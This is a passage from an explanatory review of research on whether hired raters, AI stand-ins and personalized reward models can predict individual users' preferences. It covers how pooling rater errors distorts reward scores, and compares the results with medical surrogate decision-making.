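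GPT-4 was certain about only 16% of the questions in the larger set, so a developer who kept only those answers would have fairly good predictions for those questions and none for the other 84%. People with similar profiles may differ most on the remaining questions, so knowing the individual may matter most there.

### When users and outsiders judge the same replies

The most direct test of hired raters would have users judge the answers to their own prompts and have the raters predict those judgments. Two recent studies come close to this design.

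In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025), crowd workers chatted with a bot about either an emotional experience of their own or a factual topic such as the piano. They then rated how much they liked the conversation from 1 to 5. Three outsiders read some of the conversations and rated them "as if they were the users".

Across 50 emotional conversations, the outsiders' average rating had a correlation of only 0.14 with the user's, too weak to distinguish from zero. Across 46 factual conversations, the correlation was 0.35. The true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.4 for emotional conversations and 0.1 to 0.6 for factual ones, so the samples are too small to establish that factual conversations are easier to judge. Both ranges fall short of the close match a developer would hope for.

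In one conversation, a user said they were excited to move out west, and the bot replied, "That's exciting! How are you feeling about it?" Outsiders rated the conversation 3.67 on average for preference, while the user rated it 1. The user also rated it 5 out of 5 for consistency, so incoherence was apparently not the problem.

In the factual conversations, outsiders' ratings of consistency matched users' preferences slightly better (0.47) than their guesses at those preferences did (0.35). The difference may be due to chance, but if it is real, developers might learn more about users by asking raters to judge what they can see for themselves than by asking them to imagine being the user.

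In the other study, people predict choices between replies, as raters do. For *AttuneBench*, Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) had 11 American adults hold 200 conversations with chatbots about assigned topics such as friends, money or politics. For each chatbot reply, the participant said what they would have preferred, and the chatbot wrote a second version based on this. The participant also wrote the reply they would have liked, then compared the three versions in pairs.

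Three outsiders read seven of these conversations and predicted the participants' choices. They were right 50%, 63% and 72% of the time; guessing would score 50%. Each outsider predicted over 100 choices, because every conversation had at least five exchanges with three pairs per exchange. The difference between the worst and the best is therefore probably real. It suggests that the choice of rater could matter a great deal, though three people are too few to show how common good raters are.

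Eleven language models averaged 54% on the same conversations. Across all 200 conversations, their accuracy ranged from 45% to 65%, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scoring highest. Its accuracy varied from 54% for one participant to 78% for another, so a stand-in can judge poorly for some users even when its average is higher.

The three outsiders' average accuracy of 62% may be better than it looks. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, AI users repeated their own choices 68% of the time. If the participants here were equally inconsistent, even an ideal stand-in could have scored only between 68% and 80%. But one of the three versions was the participant's own draft, so the outsiders may have done better by spotting which reply a person had written. Raters who compare two AI answers don't have that help.

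The outsiders were particularly bad at working out what participants had wanted from the conversation, such as getting advice, venting or feeling less alone. Each outsider ticked a set of goals for each conversation, and the overlap with the participant's own set (the number of goals in both sets divided by the number in either) averaged between 7% and 19%. Lubrano and colleagues suspect the outsiders may have ticked too few goals, which would lower the overlap. But a rater who mistakes venting for a request for advice will probably also prefer the wrong reply.

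Neither study covers ordinary requests for code, recipes or help with an email, which make up much of what raters judge. Dong and colleagues provide some evidence on a wider range of prompts, but only for AI stand-ins. They used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot answers in their own conversations. They gave GPT-4 a profile of the user and had it predict which of two answers the user had preferred.

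With the full profile, GPT-4 was right 72.7% of the time (calculated from the published counts), and it did just as well when it knew only the user's religion. Dong and colleagues explain that one answer was often so much better that nearly anyone would have preferred it. But on the opinion survey, accuracy fell from 63.4% with the full profile to 58.8% with religion alone.

This resembles the medical result, in which a rule that used no information about individual patients did as well as their relatives. In both cases, the stand-in's accuracy seems to come mostly from knowing what people in general want. Testing a majority guess on PRISM would make the comparison stronger, but each conversation is unique, so there is usually only one person's preference to count.

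### When no user is there to check

In other studies, outsiders judge what a user would prefer, but no real user is asked. How often the outsiders agree still limits how accurate they can be. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), pairs of annotators judged which of two systems the user would find more satisfying. Leaving out ties, they agreed 65% of the time. When they disagreed, one of them was wrong, so even if they were right every time they agreed, their average accuracy could not exceed 83%, and it may be far lower.

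The annotators agreed more often with AI judges (76%) than with each other. This could mean that the AI judges understand users, or equally that they reflect the typical outsider's view with less random variation than individual people.

*PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests AI agents that operate a computer for a user, gives a reason to think that outside raters may agree with each other because they are all missing the same information. An AI model played the user and knew the user's full need. Two human annotators saw the conversation and the agent's final answer, but not the original task. Their ratings agreed more with an outside AI judge's (kappa of 0.52 and 0.60) than with the simulated user's, but the simulated user's ratings were better at separating successful results from failed ones. Because the user was a model, this isn't evidence about what people want.

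### Whether expertise or a shared background helps

Knowing the subject seems to help raters judge search results. Chouldechova and Mease describe a 2008 study by Kinney and colleagues that compared general assessors with specialists on programming and biomedical queries. The specialists gave better and more thorough judgments, while the general assessors focused too much on whether the query's words appeared prominently on the page. For example, when a programmer searches for an error message, a page with that message in its title may not contain the fix the programmer wants.

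Bing's results suggest the same thing, since its trained workers and metrics staff did better than typical crowd workers. But these groups differed in selection, supervision and pay as well as expertise, so we can't tell which made the difference.

This differs somewhat from the findings in medicine, where doctors predicted patients' wishes less well than relatives did. The likely reason is that a specialist knows what someone who types a technical query is probably trying to do and can tell whether a page would help, whereas medical training gives a doctor little insight into whether a particular patient would rather die than live on a ventilator. If that is right, specialist raters should help much more with coding and science prompts than with questions of tone or emotional support.

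Developers could also let raters choose prompts they understand. Chouldechova and Mease cite an experiment by Law and colleagues in which some assessors picked queries from a list and others received the same queries at random. Those who picked their own reported more expertise and were less likely to change their minds about what the query meant after judging the results. The experiment did not measure accuracy.

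Sharing the user's background helps less. In the emotion study, it raised F1 from 0.28 to 0.32. This gain was statistically reliable but far smaller than the remaining gap between similar outsiders and the authors. Giving the language models the author's age, gender and race made hardly any practical difference. Two people who match on all three may still have little in common. A rater who shares the user's job, illness or hobby might understand their needs better, but the emotion study did not test this.

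Dong and colleagues describe a similar problem with profiles, which they call persona sparsity. For example, you can't infer what someone likes to drink from the fact that they are a doctor. A rater matched to a user by profession would likewise have an advantage only on prompts where the profession matters.

### Which judgments to give to outsiders

The gap between users and outsiders seems smallest when one option is better by a standard that most people share. Outsiders could tell good search results from much worse ones almost as well as the people who typed the queries, and they recognized emotions that the writer had named. The gap is larger when the right answer depends on a purpose or feeling that the person left out.

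The purpose of even a very short query can be unclear. Someone who types the name of a shop, for example, may only want its website. Thomas and colleagues warn that assessors who don't realize this won't reward results that lead there, and that collecting more labels from the same assessors can't correct the mistake.

Müller and Barroso Gstrein (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, had 124 crowd workers rate 200 conversations with chatbots that recommend things such as films. The workers rated each conversation on 18 qualities. Their combined ratings were moderately reliable for usefulness and satisfaction, but much less reliable for rapport and for how human the chatbot seemed. Ratings that depend heavily on which outsider gives them can't be an accurate guide to a user's experience, though even consistent ratings may be inaccurate.

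Many of the 18 ratings also rose and fell together, as if workers had formed one overall impression and repeated it under different headings. Müller and Barroso Gstrein call this a halo effect. If a developer adds a question about whether the user felt understood, the answers may therefore just repeat the general quality score.

To find where the gaps lie for chatbot answers, developers could copy the design that Chouldechova and Mease used for search. They could ask raters, who use chatbots too, to contribute prompts from their own histories, then show the answers to each prompt's writer and several others. Unlike the Google experiments, the test should count how often the others match the writer's own choice, and the writers should judge some pairs of answers twice to show how consistent they are. People will leave out embarrassing or confidential prompts, and perhaps badly written ones.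 The queries that Google's assessors contributed had only about half as many spelling errors as ordinary ones. Such a test would probably make outsiders look better than they are, since they have the best chance of understanding clear, impersonal prompts.

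## What happens to the errors when ratings are pooled

A wife's mistake about her husband's values affects only him, but a rater's mistake is pooled with thousands of other ratings in a training set. Pooling tends to cancel out mistakes that go in opposite directions, but buying more ratings doesn't remove mistakes that go in the same direction.

### How choices become scores

The standard formula linking a reward model's scores to raters' choices is called the Bradley–Terry model. Training uses it in reverse, to get scores from choices. If raters choose A in a share p of comparisons with B, the best-fitting scores r(A) and r(B) have the gap

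r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The right-hand side is known as the log-odds. It is zero when raters split evenly and grows as the majority for A grows.

Suppose 70% of users prefer A, a short answer, and 30% prefer B, a long one. If users did the rating themselves, the gap would be ln(0.70 / 0.30) = 0.85. Now suppose that hired raters each guess one user's preference, and that they are right 68% of the time whichever answer the user prefers. (The 68% comes from surrogates, and raters' real accuracy may differ.) Votes for A then come from raters who correctly read a user who prefers A, and from raters who misread a user who prefers B:

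0.70 × 0.68 + 0.30 × 0.32 = 0.572

A wins 57.2% of the ratings, and the gap shrinks to 0.29. A still ranks higher, as it would at any rater accuracy above 50%. But it would take about 130 ratings from these raters for A to come out ahead 95% of the time, compared with 15 from users.

The smaller gap may do little harm by itself. In the ideal case, the next training step multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*). A larger β means the developer pushes harder towards high scores. If a model at first gave A and B equally often and β were 10, it would end up giving A 95% of the time with the raters' scores, and almost always with the users' own. But if the raters' scores put the answers in the wrong order, a large β magnifies that error just as much.

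Random errors can also do harm when raters judge some things better than others. Suppose 70% of users prefer answers with a worked example and 70% prefer a warmer tone. If raters are right 90% of the time about the examples and 60% about the tone, the reward gaps would be 0.66 and 0.16. The reward model would then favor examples at the expense of tone, although the same share of users wanted each. Some methods give more weight to reliable raters, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that a single reliability figure per rater is fixed across all contexts. It can't show that a rater judges code well but sympathy badly.

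### When the errors run one way

Now suppose that raters ignore the user and report their own taste, and that 60% of them like long answers. B wins 60% of the ratings, and the order reverses. Adding raters makes this wrong result more likely. B would win the vote 79% of the time with 15 raters and 98% of the time with 101.

The order can reverse even if only some raters do this. If the remaining judgments are guesses with 68% accuracy, B comes out ahead once projections exceed about 42% of the total.

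High accuracy doesn't protect against this either. The raters in the third row of the table are right 68% of the time overall, but every mistake they make is to think that a user wants the long answer.

| How the ratings are made | Share for A | Score gap | Users who prefer the winning answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users rate for themselves | 70% | 0.85 | 70% |
| 68% accurate, errors equally likely in both directions | 57.2% | 0.29 | 70% |
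| 68% accurate, every error favours B | 38% | −0.49 | 30% |
| Raters report their own taste | 40% | −0.41 | 30% |

A developer who knows how often raters are right about each group can undo the distortion. Let a be their accuracy for users who prefer A, and b their accuracy for users who prefer B. The true share of users who prefer A is then

(p − (1 − b)) / (a + b − 1)

In the second row this gives (0.572 − 0.32) / 0.36 = 0.70, the correct value. Finding a and b requires some first-person labels, because a pooled share of 57.2% could equally come from perfect raters and a more evenly divided public. The correction fails in the last row because raters choose A 40% of the time whatever the user wants, so a + b − 1 is zero and their ratings contain no information about users.

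Real surrogates have made both kinds of error. The Wisconsin couples' mistakes about the pain scenario nearly cancelled out, so pooling their guesses would have given an almost perfect estimate of what spouses wanted as a group. In the stroke study, surrogates agreed to the standard trial less often than patients did (13.5% against 21.5%), and a larger sample would not close a gap that came from surrogates' reluctance.

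The best examples for hired raters come from search. In most of Chouldechova and Mease's experiments at Google, using more assessors could make up for their not being the query owners. More assessors could not have corrected the result for the real change that ordinary assessors disliked and owners did not. Thomas and colleagues warn about this kind of systematic error at Bing.

### Users who lose even when the raters are right

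If the chatbot gives everyone answer A, 30% of users get the answer they like less. Perfect raters would not change this, because the reward model has one score per answer and no information about who is asking.

Pooling thus turns many individual guesses into something close to a majority guess. This is a small improvement, since giving everyone A satisfies 70% of users, while giving each user what a single rater guessed would satisfy 68%. Relatives' guesses were also less accurate than the majority guess. But relatives sometimes recognize an unusual wish, which a pooled reward model can never do.

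The losses also add up across preferences. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes users who are in the minority on formality, level of detail and communication style. If users split 70 to 30 on each of these independently, a model that followed the majority would give only 34% of them what they want on all three. Where users split evenly, the scores come out about equal and the model learns nothing useful about either group. Lee, Kweon and colleagues try to solve this problem by fitting scores to each user in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026).

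### Rankings that survive disagreement

The classic evidence that rater errors cancel out comes from the TREC search tests, which the US standards institute NIST runs. In Voorhees (2000), *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, three assessors independently judged documents for each of 48 search topics. Their judgments overlapped by only about 0.4, where 1 means identical. Voorhees then ranked the competing search systems repeatedly, using different combinations of the assessors' judgments.

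The system rankings barely changed. NIST reports an average Kendall's tau of 0.938 between rankings, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. On average, about 97% of system pairs therefore kept the same order. Each system's score was an average over many documents and topics, so an assessor's unusual judgments seldom favoured one system consistently.

Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, repeated the experiment on 43 queries that had no description of what the searcher wanted. One query, "dog day afternoon meaning", could have been about a phrase or a film. Eight researchers rejudged the results, with two researchers per query. On a four-grade scale, the new judgments agreed with the original ones at a kappa of only 0.11 to 0.19, but the system rankings from the two sets of judgments still correlated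 at a tau of 0.88 to 0.90.

However, some systems built on large language models, or trained to imitate them, dropped in the rankings under the new judgments. Parry and colleagues suspect that years of development against the same test had fitted these systems to the original assessors' opinions. Training a chatbot against a reward model deliberately fits it to raters' opinions, so the stable rankings in Voorhees's study offer less reassurance about a trained chatbot than about a comparison of finished products.

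Averaging also protects only conclusions that rest on many judgments. Thomas and colleagues replaced TREC's human labels with GPT-4's. Rankings of whole systems stayed similar, with tau between 0.77 and 0.86, but rankings of the queries from hardest to easiest matched much less well, at 0.42 to 0.44, partly because there were more queries than systems and many had similar scores. A developer might likewise learn from pooled ratings which of two chatbots is better overall and still be wrong about which answer is better for a particular kind of request.

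### What a single reward model averages

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) develops a theory of what reward models learn when their input omits something that affected the ratings. This missing information, called hidden context, can be who the rater was, what the rater was trying to judge, or even the day of the week.

Hidden context is harmless when it only adds random variation that follows the same pattern for every answer. The reward model then generally ranks answers by their average value to people, which is what most developers would want. But the variation often differs between answers, because some please everyone slightly and others matter a great deal to a few people.

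Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and could mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users are well off, find the information a nuisance and lose 1 point of satisfaction, while the other 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning the grant raises average satisfaction by 3.2 points. But the answer that mentions it loses 80% of comparisons, so the reward model gives that answer the lower score. A comparison records which answer someone prefers, but not by how much. The paper proves that no method can always recover the ranking by average satisfaction from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

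When there are more than two answers, the reward model ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average probability of beating the others in the comparison set. Training produces this ranking because, at the best fit, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its average win rate in the data, so an answer that wins more often must have a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that can give each answer any score, so real reward models follow the rule only approximately.

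The rule can overturn a majority. Suppose a developer adds C, a slightly worse version of the long answer B. Sixty percent of users rank the answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against the other two | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

B now gets the highest score, although 60% of users prefer A to B and nobody has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues explain that near-duplicates like C arise naturally because language models often produce many versions of one answer. They also note that many developers first reduce the ratings for each pair to the majority's choice. Here, that would give A the highest score again, because majorities prefer it to both B and C, but it would also discard how large each minority was.

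Borda count generally favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. Critics say this rewards blandness. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) describe the result as a model built for a "mythical" user, and show that in the worst case real users' average satisfaction falls far below what was achievable. Those cases are mathematical constructions, so they show that this can happen, but not how often.

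Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested hidden context on real ratings. In a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The researchers trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The model trained on harmlessness ratings scored the harmful answer higher in 3.7% of cases, the one trained on helpfulness ratings in 52.4%, and the combined one in 25.1%. This result did not require any rater to make a mistake, because the raters had answered different questions and the combined data did not record which.

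To detect such conflicts, the researchers trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer. The range was wider when the two kinds of ratings were mixed. Judging answers by the low end of the range cut one model's rate of harmful choices from 32.1% to 13.4% without reducing its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness. Developers can use a wide range to find answers that deserve a closer look, but they can't tell from it whether users disagree with each other or raters are misreading them.

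### Raters who contradict themselves

Pooling also assumes that raters have a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that raters often have none and make up an answer on the spot because the task requires one. One person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 out of 100 for harmfulness, and an equivalent request in different words at 0.

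If such contradictions were random, pooling would cancel them out. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this on *PluriHarms*, a dataset by Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) in which 100 people each rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They sorted the prompts into themes and compared how much each rater's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied in random groups of that rater's scores. They then split the raters at the median of this measure, repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt, and took the majority label, with 50 as the cut-off for "harmful".

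Drawing only from the more consistent half of the raters, rather than from all of them, flipped the label on 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it on 11. Li and colleagues report in their abstract that filtering out inconsistent raters flips 18.6% of labels, but that figure appears to be the sum of the two results (28 of 150 is 18.7%), so 11.3% is the better estimate of the effect of filtering. Even that is probably high for ordinary data, because they deliberately chose many borderline prompts, and a random half of the raters would flip some labels too.

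The direction of the difference matters more than the number of flips. The less consistent raters gave harm scores 13.2 points lower on average, so including them makes the pooled labels more permissive. Adding more raters like them would not correct this.

The "inconsistent" raters may include careful people who judge each prompt on its merits, which could also explain their lower scores. Prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, and Li and colleagues varied the level of harm on purpose. A rater who condemns everything to do with weapons will look consistent on this measure, while one who distinguishes a history question from a request for instructions may not.

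Ghafouri and colleagues argue that carelessness alone doesn't explain the raters' contradictions, which persisted among people who passed attention checks. They also argue against relying on better statistical models to handle the noise, because a missing preference needs different treatment from a weak one. They accept that nobody yet knows whether filtering raters this way produces better reward models.

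Li and colleagues interpret disagreement in the same dataset as a sign of real differences between people. For example, raters with more experience of online abuse tended to see more harm, though personal traits alone explained only about 2% of the variation in scores. Working conditions might also shift many raters' judgments in the same direction. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that prolonged stress could change raters' preferences over time, but they present this as a possibility to audit for, not a finding.

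Filtering raters could therefore reduce random error but add systematic error if the people it excludes hold a view that many users share. When the right answer depends on what the user wants, a developer can check for this by comparing both groups' ratings with first-person labels from users. If the excluded raters match users as often as the others do, dropping them makes the ratings more consistent but no more accurate.

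## Predicting a person from their own past choices

When most users prefer short answers, a pooled reward model scores short answers higher even for the minority who prefer long ones. To serve that minority better, a developer needs information about each user, and often has some, such as earlier conversations, past ratings or a request for brevity in their settings. How much this information improves a stand-in's predictions depends on what it is about and how the stand-in uses it.

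### How personal data enters a prediction

The easiest method is to put a profile in the model's prompt, for example "retired teacher, lives alone, prefers short answers". This needs no training and works for any question, but the model has to guess what the profile implies about the choice at hand. A developer can also give the model the user's past choices, perhaps 20 pairs of answers with the user's favourite in each pair marked, and have it infer the pattern.

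A personalized reward model builds the user into the scoring formula. Few users make enough choices to train a model of their own, so developers usually learn a handful of scoring components from everybody's choices and then estimate how much each user cares about each component:

r_u(x, A) = w_u1 × r_1(x, A) + w_u2 × r_2(x, A) + … + w_uK × r_K(x, A)

Here r_1 to r_K are the shared components, and w_u1 to w_uK are the weights for user u. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split each weight into a part that all users share and a part for the individual:

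user's weight = shared weight + user's departure from it

Suppose one component measures how detailed an answer is and another how warm it is. A short answer, A, scores 1 on both. A long answer, B, scores 3 for detail and 2 for warmth. The shared weights are −0.5 for detail and 0.4 for warmth, so A gets −0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = −0.1 and B gets −0.5 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = −0.7. The standard formula for reward models converts A's lead of 0.6 into a 65% chance that a typical user picks A. Ana's weight for warmth is 1.0 higher than the typical user's, and Ben's weight for detail is 0.6 higher.

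| User | Weight on detail | Weight on warmth | Score of A | Score of B | Chance of picking A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | 65% |
| Ana | −0.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 40% |
| Ben | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 35% |

Ana and Ben both lean towards B, but for different reasons. If B were no warmer than A, it would score −0.1 with Ana and 0.7 with Ben, so Ana would switch to A and Ben would stay with B. A model with the right weights can predict this even if neither has seen such a pair.

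In practice, training forms the components from whatever patterns in the answers best account for people's choices, and it doesn't give them names like "warmth". It also penalizes large departures from the shared weights, so the weights for a user with few recorded choices stay close to the shared ones.

### What past choices add to a shared reward model

Eldagla and colleagues tested this method on PRISM, the collection of users' ratings from their own chatbot conversations, and on 200 users from Community Alignment, a five-country dataset. Those 200 users had a median of 225 choices each.

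On the Community Alignment dataset, a general-purpose reward model predicted 64% of users' choices, and training on choices from this population raised that by three percentage points. When the researchers then removed each user's individual adjustments and used the shared weights for everyone, accuracy changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point. On both datasets, the weights fitted to a user predicted that user's choices no better than another user's weights did.

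Even users with at least 250 choices gained nothing from having their own weights. The researchers also tested 60 new users, fitting each one's departure from the shared weights to 5, 10, 25 or 50 choices. The personal weights never predicted better than the shared ones, and with five choices they did 1.2 points worse because the model was fitting noise.

The users' choices were therefore useful as evidence about users in general rather than about each individual. A developer who collects first-person choices can use them to improve the shared reward model even if personalization fails.

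The method can detect individual tastes when they are strong enough. With 60 simulated users who had sharply different tastes, a user's own weights predicted their choices correctly 91% of the time, compared with 52% for a single shared set. When the researchers planted an artificial preference in the PRISM data, accuracy on it rose from 54% to about 83%. Real users may differ more subtly, or in ways that the model's representation of an answer doesn't capture, so the result doesn't show that PRISM's users all want the same thing.

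It does cast doubt on some earlier successes. LoRe, an influential method of the same kind, had much higher reported accuracy. Eldagla and colleagues found that its released code stored each preferred answer as plain text and each rejected answer as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the rejected answer by its punctuation. Once they fixed this, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the general-purpose model. LoRe's developers indicated that the bug had affected their published figures.

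Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had more success with a different design. In *P-GenRM*, they trained a language model to describe what the user wants in the current situation, turn that description into weighted criteria, and score each answer against them. They tested it on parts of PRISM and of Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots' answers. Earlier researchers had selected these parts because they were hard and left room for personal taste.

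| Reward model (all built on the same 8-billion-parameter model) | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Shared, with no user information | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| Three older personalized models | 57–58% | 57–58% |
| SynthesizeMe, which adds a written description of the user | 69.8% | 62.8% |
| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, averaging 24 scores per answer | 75.9% | 68.1% |

On PRISM, P-GenRM beats the shared model by two points, or by almost five with the extra scores. That may be a sizable part of the possible gain, because the ceiling would be between 68% and 80% if PRISM's users are as inconsistent as those in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

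Some of the gain may come from P-GenRM reasoning in writing before it scores, which the shared model does not do, rather than from personal data. But P-GenRM also seems to use something specific to the user. Averaging eight scores based on the user's own history gave 65.8% on PRISM, while averaging eight based on the histories of similar users gave 57.7%. This is a reason to be cautious about filling gaps in a user's record with data from similar users, although a few such scores did help when P-GenRM combined them with a larger number based on the user's own history.

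### Profiles and stated criteria

Demographic details add very little. When Zhang and colleagues gave an untrained 8-billion-parameter model PRISM users' age, gender, religion and similar facts, its accuracy rose from 52.6% to 53.0%. Giving it their past choices raised accuracy to 56.2%. A model nearly nine times larger showed the same pattern. Both models remained well below the shared reward model's 63.3%, so a developer who has a trained reward model would lose accuracy by replacing it with a prompted model and a profile.

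The researchers also compared different kinds of profile on a sample of PRISM, using OpenAI's o3. Without user information, o3 was right 62.4% of the time. It scored 63.3% with demographics and 64.2% with users' own instructions about how an AI should answer. Combining those instructions with a description that o3 inferred itself and the user's ratings of qualities such as factuality gave 66.2%. The order is plausible, but the differences are small. In the researchers' main test, o3 scored 56.3% without user information, so the change of sample or prompt made more difference than any profile.

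*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect for criteria that apply to the question itself. The benchmark has 2,830 questions about art, lifestyle and society. Each question comes from a different user and has about five criteria based on what that user needed. For each question, a language model wrote one answer to meet the criteria and another to avoid them. A reward model gets the question right if it scores the first answer higher.

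Without any information about the user, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. Most other models scored between 60% and 75%. When Gemini 3 Flash had the user's criteria, it was right 98% to 99% of the time.

The 98% result is less impressive than it appears because the judge picked the better answer using the same criteria the writer had used to improve it. Gemini 3 Flash was both writer and judge, and no user chose between the answers. The result shows that a model can apply criteria once it has them, but not that real users would choose by those criteria 98% of the time.

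The 70–75% is also hard to interpret because a model could score well above the 50% expected from guessing without knowing anything about the user. Ma and colleagues explain that many personal criteria overlap with what makes an answer good for anybody. They write that the paired answers differ only in how well they meet the criteria, but their own annotators also rated the rejected answers lower for helpfulness, at about 4.4 out of 5 compared with 4.9. A simple classifier given only the frequency of words such as "the" and "of" could identify the chosen answer 61% to 65% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that style is not a reliable shortcut, and reward models did keep nearly all their accuracy when every answer was rewritten.

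Adding up to ten of the user's earlier questions to the prompt made standard reward models less accurate. The researchers also trained a separate model to infer the user's likely criteria from the history and the current question. When they gave the reward model these criteria instead of the history, accuracy recovered and often rose above the level without a history. A past question about watercolour paper reveals little about what someone wants from an answer on museum etiquette, but a guess such as "wants practical steps" is at least in a form that the reward model can apply.

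Higher accuracy on such tests doesn't guarantee better chatbot answers. Ma and colleagues used six reward models to select answers from a small chatbot, and then to train the chatbot. An AI judge that had the users' criteria scored the results. Both times, the reward model with the lowest benchmark accuracy produced the second-best results.

### Learning one person's rule from 20 choices

Questions about who should get a scarce kidney suit this kind of prediction unusually well, because every case involves the same few considerations. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, used choices from 132 people who had each decided 40 times which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in characteristics such as age and drinking habits. For each person, the researchers gave a stand-in 20 of that person's choices and had it predict the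 other 20.

| Stand-in | Without the person's choices | With 20 of them |
|---|---|---|
| Eight prompted language models | 54–64% | 51–64% |
| Decision tree fitted to the person | – | 76.6% |
| Small neural network fitted to the person | – | 82.4% |

Four of the eight language models became more accurate when given the person's choices, and four became less accurate. The largest gain was about six points, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fitted models are far simpler. The decision tree, for example, had at most four levels and sorted cases by a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether one patient is much younger. It had no background knowledge of kidneys or ethics, but it made much better use of the same 20 examples than the language models did.

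The comparison did not include a baseline that always guesses the majority's choice, so it cannot show whether 20 choices are enough to learn someone's values. A model fitted to one person's choices may have learned a rule that nearly everybody follows, such as favouring younger patients and lighter drinkers. In a separate set of 14 kidney choices that Dickerson and colleagues also used, people picked the more popular patient 82.7% of the time, so the majority baseline would have scored about the same there as the neural network did here (82.4%). Those 14 choices were probably easier, since in nine of them the patients differed in only one respect. Testing a model fitted to everyone else's choices would have shown how much of the neural network's accuracy depended on the person's own choices.

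The language models also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may learn better from examples. Even older ones sometimes seem to learn from them. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* gave GPT-4 the past choices of 50 simulated cancer patients, who traded off survival, health limitations and cost. GPT-4 was right 70.5% of the time with 28 examples. In an experiment that varied the number of examples, accuracy rose from 53% with five to 64% with ten and then levelled off. The researchers generated these patients from real patients' answers, and simulated people may choose more consistently than real ones.

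Both studies suggest that predicting a person's choices takes at least ten to twenty of their past choices, all about the same trade-off. An ordinary user's record might instead include one choice between two recipes, one between two cover letters and one between two explanations of inflation. This variety could explain why even 250 choices did not improve predictions on Community Alignment.

### Predictors for patients

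Medical researchers have proposed similar tools to help surrogates. A demographic predictor bases its prediction on people who resemble the patient, unlike the rule that Shalowitz and colleagues tested. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* describes how such a tool might show that most young women with a comatose patient's background would not want tube feeding to continue in her condition. The prediction works only if her wishes are not too unusual.

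*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* tested the idea on 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of health and ageing. The researchers trained three models to predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. One used only demographic facts, another used information a hospital would probably have on record, and a third used richer information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best was 70.6% accurate.

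That is useful because no relative has to be available or bear the strain of guessing. But predicting the most common answer for everyone would achieve much of the 70.6% accuracy. In *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, a study of 1,469 people from the same Swiss survey, 65.2% wanted resuscitation. Predicting "yes" for everyone would therefore have been right about 65% of the time, and the best model would have avoided about one in six of the resulting errors. The two samples are not identical, so this comparison is approximate.

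In the second Swiss study, only 9.3% of respondents knew that a 70-year-old whose heart stops outside hospital is very unlikely to survive until discharge. Those who knew this were 18 percentage points less likely to want resuscitation, after adjustment for health and social background. A model trained on these answers may correctly predict that a person wants resuscitation, even though a short talk with a doctor would change their mind.

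A 2026 study trained a predictor on each person's own answers to dilemmas. Across 12 pairs of a person and a surrogate, the predictor matched the person's choices 81.7% of the time, compared with 55.0% for surrogates on their own and 61.7% for surrogates with the predictor's help.

These percentages fit a total of 60 decisions, five per pair, of which the predictor got 49 right, the surrogates 33, and the surrogates with help 37. The gap between 49 and 33 is too large to dismiss as luck, but one unusually predictable person could shift the predictor's score by several points. The surrogates also did worse than the usual 68%, so the scenarios may have been hard or the surrogates may have been poor at predicting. The predictor's score means little without the score from always guessing the majority's choice in the same scenarios.

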